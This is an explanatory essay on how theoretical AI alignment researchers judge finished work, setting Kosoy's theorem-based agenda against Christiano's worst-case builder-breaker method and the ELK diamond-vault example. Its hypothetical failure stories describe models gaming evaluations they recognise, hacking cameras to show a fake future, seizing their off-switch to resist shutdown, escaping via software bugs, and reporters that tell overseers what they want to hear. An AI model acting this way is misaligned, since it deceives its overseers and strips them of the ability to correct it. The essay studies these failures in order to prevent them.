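# Proof and heuristic argument in theoretical AI alignment: what counts as a finished result

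## The dispute and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, describes the goal as a superintelligent machine that carries out requests as people meant them. Most researchers approach the problem by experiment: they train a model, test it, and change the training if it misbehaves. A smaller group works on theory. They build mathematical and philosophical models of what an AI system is and could do, and try to work out what follows. These theorists have long disagreed about when a piece of theoretical work is finished. Some want a theorem, while others want an argument that has survived every counterexample they can invent, or an estimate that matches experiment. Some would settle for a concept that no longer confuses people.

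*Theory*, a page in an online survey of alignment research, sorts the theoretical work into nine branches. One is agent foundations, the mostly mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimization are. In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an independent researcher in that area, defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns a detailed model of the world and uses it to make long-term plans, which includes people. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, consist of billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some theorists try to prove that a safety procedure would work given enough data, training time and network size. Others study the networks themselves and want explanations precise enough to predict which new inputs will cause extreme behaviour.

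### Why experiments leave the question open

The obvious way to learn whether an AI system behaves well is to run it and observe what it does, and Kosoy, for one, wants more of this. But the systems that worry theorists most, ones that could out-plan people in the open world, do not exist yet, so researchers have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Kosoy argues that data alone cannot support the extrapolation, because a trend can hold for a long time and then break at a change of regime that was not visible in the measurements, or developers can switch to an algorithm that behaves quite differently. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

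Tests provide weaker evidence about a model that can recognise when it is being tested. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems already know when someone is evaluating them. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that he founded and now leads again.) A model whose only goal was wide deployment would do whatever looks good in every evaluation, so we should expect a clean record from it as well as from an honest model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* lists more ordinary ways for a model to do well in training and then act unsafely elsewhere: the inputs change, an adversary writes a worst-case prompt, or human oversight fails.

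Petillo put to Kosoy, roughly, the view that theory should wait for data. Researchers would collect data on the systems people actually use, look for patterns, and revise the theory when new data contradict it. Kosoy replied that the revision may come too late, and that AI differs from physics because its objects are algorithms, which people can study mathematically without running them. She grants that the mathematics needs assumptions about the real world and that those call for observation, so theory still depends partly on experiment. The case for theory does not seem to depend much on timing, since Kosoy and Christiano both work on theory despite very different forecasts. Kosoy expected several decades to pass before AI became dangerous enough for revision to come too late. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, he saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow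 the government within a year.

The same shortage of data makes it hard to agree on what "finished" means. An experimenter can point to a measurement that others can repeat, but someone with a theory of machines that nobody has built has no such check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction between research that experiments or formal methods can check and the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research and considers harder to evaluate. Much of the dispute is about what should replace the missing experiment.

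### Proof, conjecture, heuristic argument, formalization

A *proof* is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and the steps must accept the conclusion. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are integers, so their sum is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is a multiple of two. This proof covers every pair of odd numbers, including pairs nobody has checked. A *theorem* is a claim that has a proof.

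A *conjecture* is an exact claim that people believe, or at least take seriously, without a proof. Leonhard Euler's conjecture of 1769 implied that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved the conjecture by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A *heuristic argument* supports a conclusion without proving it, and further considerations can overturn it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, mentions twin primes, which are prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, about one n in 190 would begin such a pair. The proportion falls as the numbers grow, but so slowly that the argument predicts infinitely many pairs. The same argument also predicts infinitely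 many pairs of primes one apart, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The faulty step is the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation.

*Formalization* replaces an informal idea with an exact mathematical definition. Suppose three people want to divide a cake fairly. "Fair" could mean that each person thinks their own piece is worth at least a third of the cake, or that nobody would prefer someone else's piece. A person who values the three pieces at a third, a half and a sixth of the cake, and gets the one worth a third, has a fair share under the first definition but not the second, because they would prefer the piece worth a half. Both definitions are exact, and no theorem can show which one people had in mind.

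### What MIRI wrote in 2013

The argument over proof in alignment goes back at least to 2013 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more or less the first organisation to work on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI changed its focus from strategy to technical research at the start of that year, according to a speaker explaining its choices in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) set out the path the technical work should follow, with causation as the model. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. MIRI hoped to take people's fuzzy wishes for a benevolent AI through the same steps,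 from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. It also warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than mathematics into machines, because they tend to leave something out. Its example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had announced that this solved the problem of induction, but MIRI held that it did not quite do so. Adam Shimi later objected, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), that the goal is to stop being confused, and that mathematics is welcome but optional. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the post had only described research that begins with loose ideas and tries to move in more formal directions, and that Pearl's work was itself a case of people becoming less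 confused.

A month before that post, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) had used examples from cryptography to show the limits of proofs. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only if they could factor a very large number, which people assume, without proof, to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Attackers can sometimes also break a system by measuring the power a computer draws while it encrypts, which security proofs usually ignore. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error.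 MIRI's message for AI was "If we prove it correct, it might work", along with the claim that without a proof it definitely would not. The examples support the caution about proofs but not the claim that an unproven system will fail, since none of them concerns a system that failed because it lacked a proof.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether a piece of theory is "rigorous" may be asking whether the claim is exact, whether anyone has proved it, or whether the mathematics fits the real system. These questions can have different answers for the same piece of theory.

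Unlike Euler's claim, which was exact but unproved and false, some claims are only nearly exact. The central conjecture in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states in symbols how fast and how accurate a certain kind of estimating procedure should be, but it also requires the procedure to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. ARC's researchers think their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough for the conjecture to guide their work. They may well be right, but nobody could prove the conjecture in its present form.

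MIRI's post on proofs quotes a 2005 remark by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Informal reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If an argument has a hundred steps that are each 99 percent reliable and fail independently, the chance that they all hold is only about 37 percent. Informal arguments can recover some of that reliability when several separate lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion, and people make mistakes in proofs too, as the broken signature scheme shows.

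Rabin's theorem was correct, but his system ran into trouble because Rivest's attacker did something that the definition of an attack had left out. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) accepts that this can happen in alignment too, but argues that a proof is still worth having because it limits the remaining doubt to the model's assumptions, whereas a sequence of heuristic steps may hide an unstated assumption at any point. She compares the remaining risk to that of a secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password, and she expects checking the assumptions to draw on physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. How much this helps depends on whether the assumptions are easier to check than the original question was, which is far from obvious for assumptions about human values, for example.

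### One question under four standards

Suppose a company has trained a model and asks its theorists whether the model will behave well on inputs nobody has tried. Theorists disagree about what would count as an answer.

| Standard | The work is finished when | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem standard | someone has proved an exactly stated claim from stated assumptions | Vanessa Kosoy |
| Worst-case reasoning | nobody can find a plausible story in which the proposal fails | Paul Christiano and the early ARC |
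| Heuristic estimate | a number derived from simplifying assumptions agrees with what happens | today's ARC; researchers from physics |
| Deconfusion | people can think about the topic without talking nonsense | the MIRI tradition |

Kosoy would first want to define the environments the model might meet, its goal, and what counts as behaving well. The answer would then be a theorem about the learning algorithm, typically a regret bound, which is a proved limit on how much worse the algorithm does than the best policy for its environment. The theorem would cover untried inputs because it would hold for every environment in a stated class. Kosoy does not claim to have such a theorem for present-day models. They are trained by deep learning, and she says nobody can yet explain mathematically why it works. She hopes for either a theory of deep learning or new algorithms that come with a theory.

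Christiano and the early ARC shifted the question from the finished model to the training method. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker looks for a plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives its makers and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. A method is acceptable if it is described in detail and years of trying have turned up no such story. Christiano did not expect this process to end in a literal proof of safety.

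ARC today would answer with a number. Suppose that a detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and that each holds on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the three are independent, ARC multiplies their probabilities and gets a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million inputs, while random testing would need about 10¹⁸ to find the catastrophe rate directly. The estimate depends on independence, because if the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore wants a mechanistic estimator, a procedure that works from the network's internals, never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and can incorporate an argument about a hidden relation when someone supplies it.

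The researchers from physics share ARC's liking for quantities and rely more on measurement. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) compares the present with the age of steam, when people had high-pressure engines that were far too valuable to give up, but the thermodynamics that explained them came only decades later. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical science of how neural networks learn. An answer of this kind would be a law that relates training conditions to later behaviour, and people would trust it because its predictions keep matching what they measure.

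Researchers in the MIRI tradition would be suspicious of the question itself. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) describes deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense, and says he is still somewhat confused about what "optimization" and "aiming" mean. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Likewise, a model that does badly on a new input might be skilfully pursuing a target its developers never intended, or it might just be unable to handle the input. An acceptable answer would explain what it means for a trained system to have such a target, clearly enough that the company could ask a better question.

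Several of these people use more than one standard, and Christiano has championed two. Kosoy accepts conjectures backed by strong evidence, as cryptographers do, as well as semi-formal arguments and even analogies between a simple algorithm that has a theory and a messier one that does not. ARC hopes to prove worst-case bounds for its estimators but expects the estimators to do much better in practice. MIRI has produced a good deal of mathematics, including logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts. Soares lists logical induction among MIRI's successes and values it as a clue to why people say "probably" in mathematics.

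## The case for demanding theorems

Vanessa Kosoy wants theorems because she expects people to need an AI very unlike anything they have tested. She told Petillo that an AI which does nothing is safe but protects nobody from a dangerous AI that someone else builds. A useful safe system would have to model the world and plan better than people do. Today's language models learn largely by imitating people, so a superhuman planner would work far outside its training data, and nobody knows whether its good behaviour would carry over. More data of the same kind may not help enough, because complicated concepts take more examples to learn and human values are very complicated.

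In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy poses a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand. If an AI they design lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If the AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. The second half is not obvious, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, although they could observe its effects on patients.

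Kosoy also sees a hint that general guarantees about learning exist. Evolution selected humans for things like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. Some property of how they learn presumably explains this, and she wants to state it exactly and prove it. Her programme takes its name from learning theory, the mathematics of how much data an algorithm needs to learn something.

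### Requirements first, algorithm second

Many alignment researchers begin with an algorithm that might grow into a very capable AI, and then try to make it safe. Most of them start with deep neural networks, though Steven Byrnes, who draws this contrast in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, starts with the human brain. Kosoy instead begins by writing down *desiderata*, exact conditions that would make any algorithm meeting them safe, and then looks for an algorithm that provably meets them.

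One of her desiderata is the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had carried on alone. Kosoy has proposed an algorithm to meet it, which Byrnes explains roughly as follows. The user and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either types or lets the user type. The user regularly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail over the next hour, the next eight hours and so on. From this the AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions tend to work out. When the AI takes over for an hour, it draws, say, five plans at random from those the user might have followed and carries out the most promising one. It does not search for the best plan overall, because the best-looking plan might be a disaster it has misjudged. If the user is right that their own next hour has at most a 1 percent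 chance of disaster, the chance that any of the five plans is disastrous is at most 5 percent, however badly the AI ranks them. The AI takes over only if the expected gain outweighs the extra risk.

This guarantee holds only if the user judges the risk of disaster correctly. It also covers only what the AI types, so it would not apply if the AI escaped through a bug in the operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but such computation is extremely slow.

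Byrnes doubts that it matters much in itself whether researchers start from a desideratum or an algorithm, since anyone who proves something useful about an algorithm can call the proven property a desideratum afterwards. But starting from a desideratum settles in advance what would count as finishing. Researchers who start from an algorithm can keep fixing failures without knowing how many remain.

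### What a regret bound promises

The theorems Kosoy wants are mostly regret bounds. Suppose that a gambler has two slot machines and 10,000 pulls. Each pull wins or loses one dollar, and each machine has fixed odds that the gambler doesn't know. The gambler has to find out which machine is better, and every pull on the worse one costs money. Mathematicians call this a two-armed bandit. If m is the average winnings per pull on the better machine, the regret after T pulls is

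R(T) = T × m − E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the winnings on pull t and E stands for the expected value. Regret is the difference between what someone who knew the odds would expect to win and what the gambler expects to win. A regret bound is a proof that R(T) stays below a stated amount, whatever the odds are.

One well-known algorithm estimates each machine's payoff optimistically, by adding a bonus to its average winnings so far. The bonus shrinks as the gambler pulls that machine more often. The algorithm chooses the machine with the higher total. If that estimate is about right, the gambler is already on a good machine. If it is too high, the pull provides information that brings it down, so this cannot happen very often.

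*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the standard results for K machines and T pulls. The best algorithms have regret of at most a constant times √(KT), and every algorithm has regret of at least a tenth of √(KT) for some odds. With two machines and 10,000 pulls, √(KT) is about 141, so the gambler's ignorance costs about $141, or $0.014 a pull, up to a constant factor. With a million pulls, the total rises to about $1,414, but the cost per pull falls to $0.0014.

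The constant can matter a lot. For the simple version of the optimistic algorithm, the bound is 8√(KT ln T) + 3K, which comes to about $3,440 for two arms and 10,000 pulls, or 34 cents a pull.

The square root comes from machines that are hard to tell apart. If their average winnings differ by d dollars, the gambler needs roughly 1/d² pulls to notice, and each pull on the worse machine costs an average of d dollars. The gambler notices a large difference quickly and loses little to a tiny one, so the worst difference is in between. For 10,000 pulls, it is about one cent, which takes roughly all 10,000 pulls to detect and can cost about $100 by then.

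*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero and the algorithm eventually learns the best policy. A bound like √(KT) also shows how long that takes, unlike a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

To get safety from such a theorem, researchers must choose what the rewards measure. If an AI lost points for every person it killed, low regret would mean few deaths. Byrnes's example is deliberately silly, but it shows that the difficulty lies in the scoring rule and the assumptions.

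### Traps

Learning by trial and error works for slot machines because no single pull matters much. But an agent might instead face two doors, where it must walk through one at the start and can never come back. In one possible environment, the left door leads to a room that pays $1 every round and the right door leads to a room that pays nothing. In the other environment, the rooms are swapped.

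Suppose the agent chooses the left door with probability p. Its regret after T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Every policy therefore loses at least half the possible reward in one of the two environments, however long the agent plays. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss is at least $5,000.

Kosoy calls an irreversible mistake like the bad door a trap. Most known regret bounds either assume there are no traps or let the agent start again after each attempt. This is a serious gap for alignment, since an AI acting on humanity's behalf would fall into a trap if it took over the world and killed everyone.

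In Kosoy's proposal, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent at each step either acts or hands control to a human, who is assumed never to enter a trap and at least sometimes to take the best action. With the two doors, the agent would let the human choose. The agent takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take, and it asks less and less often. Under these assumptions, Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments that contain traps and allow no second attempt.

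Much of the difficulty has moved to the human, who has to tell good actions from traps. It is not clear that anyone will be able to do this for the first superhuman AI. Kosoy starts with whatever simplifying assumptions she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxes them. An earlier version required the best action to be the human's most likely one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the human sometimes takes the best action and avoids traps, and the shared-keyboard algorithm requires even less.

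Regret bounds can fail even without traps. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after it enters a password of 40 binary digits, and it has unlimited attempts. No mistake is permanent, and the environment is easy to describe. Yet the agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average, so a regret bound that depended only on the environment's complexity could not be small. Kosoy hopes to fix this by separating what an agent could infer from what is random, but in 2023 she had only a proposed form for the bound.

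### When no hypothesis is exactly true

The slot-machine results assume fixed odds. More generally, many regret bounds assume that a learning algorithm's class of hypotheses about its environment contains one that is exactly true. Learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*. It makes learning much easier, because evidence accumulates in favour of the true hypothesis until the algorithm relies on it.

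Real environments violate the assumption. Appel and Kosoy argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the agent. The world also contains the computer that runs the AI. Other agents make this worse, because if Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes.

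Learning theorists already had ways to relax realizability. They could allow regret to grow in proportion to T, at a rate that depends on how far the truth is from the nearest hypothesis. But this typically requires a hypothesis that is nearly right everywhere, and realistic approximations are often badly wrong in some situations. They could also let the environment change adversarially and compare the algorithm with the best fixed choice in hindsight, but this soon becomes intractable in reinforcement learning.

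Kosoy's own approach, developed with Alex Appel, is *infra-Bayesianism*. A Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution, which gives a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose the world is an endless string of zeros and ones, and the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered digit is zero. The set contains every distribution for which that holds, whatever it implies about the other digits. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if no computer could predict the even-numbered digits.

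An agent that reasons this way values each action at the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set allows, and takes the action with the highest value. People sometimes bet like this. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because it would make the values of the two bets add up to $100, as they do for the first urn. An agent that allows every probability from 40 to 60 percent values each bet on the second urn at $40, and each bet on the first at $50.

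The formula for regret stays the same except that m becomes v, the highest average reward that any action guarantees in the worst case. This is a weaker standard. To simplify an example from Kosoy's thesis, suppose a city has two settings for its traffic lights. The first scores 8 on days when people drive to the beach and 2 on days when they drive to the cinema, while the second scores 5 either way. If people's choices are completely unpredictable, v is 5, and an algorithm that always uses the second setting has no regret, even if people go to the beach every day. But if the algorithm's hypotheses also include "people always go to the beach", and that hypothesis is true, low regret requires an average close to 8. In general, as Appel and Kosoy point out, an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

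### The theorems so far

By the end of 2025 this programme had produced theorems, mostly about simple settings. Kosoy's thesis extends the slot-machine results to sets of distributions. In the full traffic example, the algorithm can choose from infinitely many timings for the lights. Drivers divide their trips between beach and cinema as they like, and may change their habits abruptly when the lights change. The regret still grows only about as fast as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

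Appel and Kosoy then studied a setting in which the agent takes many actions in each episode and then starts again. The previous regret bound grew like T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows like √T. Over a million episodes, that reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring factors for episode length and the number of states and actions. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's experience contains enough information to achieve this regret, but not that a real computer could use it in time. The setting also rules out permanent traps, because the agent starts again after each episode.

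Kosoy has also shown that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems like Newcomb's. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box that holds a thousand dollars. Environments that contain such a predictor are hard for ordinary theories to handle because the agent cannot simulate something that simulates the agent.

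There is still no theorem for what Kosoy calls a *frugal universal prior*, a way of weighting hypotheses that would favour simple ones, include models rich enough for the real world, and let an agent learn and plan in reasonable time. She has made some progress. In a November 2025 talk at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, she presented efficient algorithms for predicting sequences without randomness. The bound on their mistakes grows with a measure of the sequence's complexity.

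A proof of alignment seems much further away. Kosoy's criterion is that an aligned AI maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. Her candidate design, physicalist superimitation, would identify the agents in the world, pick out the user, infer the user's goals from behaviour, and pursue them better than the user could. In 2023 the design was informal, and it relied on an informal conjecture that two agents of the right kind who share most of their evidence end up with similar beliefs. She did state a conjecture about inferring goals precisely. The conjecture was roughly that if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for two different utility functions, the two functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. It turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may hold. This is a small point in favour of her standard, because a vaguer claim would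 have been much harder to refute.

Kosoy doesn't exaggerate her progress. In 2023 she wrote that most of the work was still ahead, and the abstract of her last Sydney talk, in December 2025, says that current knowledge is insufficient for building an aligned superintelligence.

### Byrnes: the hard part may be missing

Byrnes thinks Kosoy is doing great work, but he distrusts one pattern of argument. Suppose a regret bound shows that an AI will do nearly as well as possible on a carefully chosen objective. Stopping people from switching it off would lower its score, so the theorem rules that out. Byrnes has found resistance to shutdown a very hard problem for every realistic algorithm he has considered, and he suspects that such an easy argument hides the hard part.

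Kosoy replied with an analogy to cryptography. A security proof rules out every attack on a protocol, within the assumptions of the model, without having to list them. Such proofs take a lot of hard work, and she expects the same for AI. This seems a good answer to the charge that the argument is too easy. One of the best reasons to want a proof is that it can rule out failures nobody has thought of.

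Byrnes has a more specific worry about how an AI would learn enough to be useful. To predict better than people can what will help them, it would have to invent new concepts. He doubts that an algorithm can do this just by adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses on a list. It would need to try out lines of thought, learn which ones are useful, and set itself subgoals. An AI helping to invent a microscope might study abstract geometry because it could be relevant to lenses. It might also work out that taking control of its own off-switch would help it understand lenses. The danger would then arise while the AI was still learning about the world. Byrnes expects that if a regret bound for such an algorithm exists, its proof would have to address these dangers explicitly.

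Kosoy agrees that an AI would learn this way, and says she is trying to formalize it with a model of agents that choose which computations to run and learn from the results. She says she has in mind a class of desiderata rather than a class of algorithms, since a regret bound limits how badly an algorithm performs but leaves open how it works. She also claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must satisfy such a bound for some natural choice of prior, whether or not anyone can prove it yet.

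If Byrnes is right, attempts to prove a bound for these algorithms will fail until someone solves the problems he worries about. Those failures would be useful warnings, so they would not refute Kosoy's standard. They would, however, count against her hope of meeting it with the kind of proof that learning theorists write now.

### Shah: people extrapolate without theorems

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, challenged Kosoy's premise in an online discussion. He agreed that people need some way to extrapolate from experiments, but did not see why it had to be mathematics with theorems. He said that he has no mathematical theory of how to write code and rarely proves his programs correct, yet copes well with new programming problems. Kosoy replied that she doesn't write out proofs for easy code either, but could turn her reasoning into a proof if she wanted to. For harder tasks, such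 as solving systems of equations or estimating the position of a moving object, she picks an algorithm because someone has proved that it works. She had also mentioned making a sandwich without any theory, and Shah asked how that kind of extrapolation differed from arguments about AI. She answered that the need for theory generally grows with the stakes and with how unusual the task is, and gave the example of sending a spacecraft to Mars, which leaves little room for trial and error.

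Shah mainly doubted whether proofs about complex real environments are possible without unrealistic assumptions. Bridges have collapsed because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing. Shah argued that engineers who had never thought of resonance would either fail to prove their bridge safe or prove it from false assumptions. Kosoy answered that nobody has to think of resonance in advance, because it follows from the equations for the simplest vibrating objects. A proof that the bridge withstands every force within certain limits of strength and rhythm would cover resonance. But the engineers still have to choose those limits correctly, and Shah's point was that they might consider only wind and traffic when choosing them.

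He also argued that a rougher method can be better when time is short. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin 21 times and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You could build a simple machine that misreports each flip 1 percent of the time, or try to build a perfect machine, with a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time. The simple machine gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time. Trying to build the perfect one gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, if you guess whenever you fail to finish. Trying for the perfect machine is better only if the chance of finishing it exceeds about 93 percent.

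Shah meant the example to illustrate a trade-off, and its numbers are not estimates for AI. Kosoy accepted that under time pressure it might be best to combine unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning. But she didn't see why researchers should give up on realistic models so soon, since they could prepare fallbacks at the same time and would probably learn something valuable even if the attempt failed. The example also assumes that the simple machine's error rate is known. Nobody knows the error rate of informal arguments about superhuman AI, and Kosoy's case for theorems rests largely on that.

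## The case for worst-case argument without proof

Like Kosoy, Paul Christiano wants a method that works on systems nobody has built yet, but he does not ask for a theorem. In *My research methodology* (2021), he sets out to prevent what he calls *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training technique prevents this usually depends on things researchers don't know, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how they change as they grow. Christiano wants a technique that works however those facts turn out.

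He plays both builder and breaker, alternately proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. Being safe but unable to compete with unsafe algorithms also counts as failure. If he finds such a story, he repairs the algorithm or drops it. Otherwise, he makes the algorithm more detailed, because detailed algorithms are easier to break. When every algorithm on his list has failed and he has no new ideas, he adds detail to the failure stories, in case one turns out to be implausible.

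One of Christiano's examples is an AI that learns from human ratings. It predicts a video of what each plan would lead to, people rate some of these videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video it predicts they would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters. It finds a plan that gathers influence in ways they can't see and uses that influence to hack the cameras. The cameras then show a fictional future more attractive than any real one. Christiano thought this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He rejected the algorithm because he knew of nothing that ruled the story out.

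### What makes a story plausible

Asked when a story is good enough, Christiano said he considers it "basically plausible until proven implausible". A story fails if its details contradict each other or something he knows about the world.

Christiano gives an example in which this nearly happened. In a scheme called imitative generalization, developers search for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the same data as the AI. He imagined that the best description might be in terms of atoms. People could use it to predict what a camera will show, but it would leave out how atoms relate to anything people care about, because adding that would not improve the predictions. Then he noticed that the story was impossible, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the scheme still failed in the same way when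 he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that were also alien to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

The method depends on the researcher's judgment. Rohin Shah, who liked the method, pointed out that one story seems to defeat every algorithm: the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails in it, and the circumstance arises. Christiano said that he starts from roughly that story but wants to know what the rule is and why it makes the model kill people. He adds as much detail as he can, though nobody could specify a billion parameters one at a time. Sometimes he finds an argument that the remaining details could be filled in. At other times, he admitted, "I'm just pretty convinced for heuristic reasons." Shah answered that he didn't think he could reproduce those intuitions. That seems to me a serious weakness in a standard for finished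 work, because two people who disagree about a story may have no way to resolve it, whereas a proof can convince people whose intuitions differ.

Christiano does not demand theorems, because the problem is not precise enough to have them. Nobody has defined what counts as a plausible story, or listed the facts about the world that an algorithm may rely on. Computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case, but their worst case might be a graph on which the algorithm runs slowly. They may first describe the graph loosely, as two dense clusters with a couple of edges between them. If challenged, they could list every vertex and edge, but nobody can specify a story about the world that completely. Christiano takes some comfort from cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of security.

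Neither the breaker nor the builder needs to prove a theorem. One concrete way an algorithm could fail is enough to require more work from the builder, and an algorithm that survives still has to be tested in experiments.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents several rounds of this game. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to tell people.

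The builder first proposes attaching a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and they are sure what happened. They hope it will keep answering honestly in hard cases.

The breaker then describes two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, and training does not favour the direct translator. If people sometimes mislabel an example, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. If the AI later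 swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would find. They think it plausible that the proposal would work, but they reject it because it might not.

The builder repairs the proposal by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong while the direct translator gets it right, so training favours honest reporting.

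The breaker replies with a better simulator that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This simulator misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, in which case the direct translator would also be wrong, so the two reporters again perform equally well. But a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about, and a simulated human would miss this however thoroughly it checked.

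In later rounds the builder uses AI assistants to extend human knowledge. The breaker answers that training a network might discover useful facts with far fewer resources than anyone would need to explain them, so adding the explanations would take much more than building the vault's AI alone. The builder also tries penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks. But the predictor could be so large that translating its concepts is more complicated than simulating a person. A penalty on slow reporters holds up better, because simulating a person may require difficult inferences, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The breaker can only reply that the training questions might be too easy for this difference to matter, and Christiano and colleagues leave this open. ARC's *ELK prize results*, from a later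 contest for proposals, describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among stories that fit the video.

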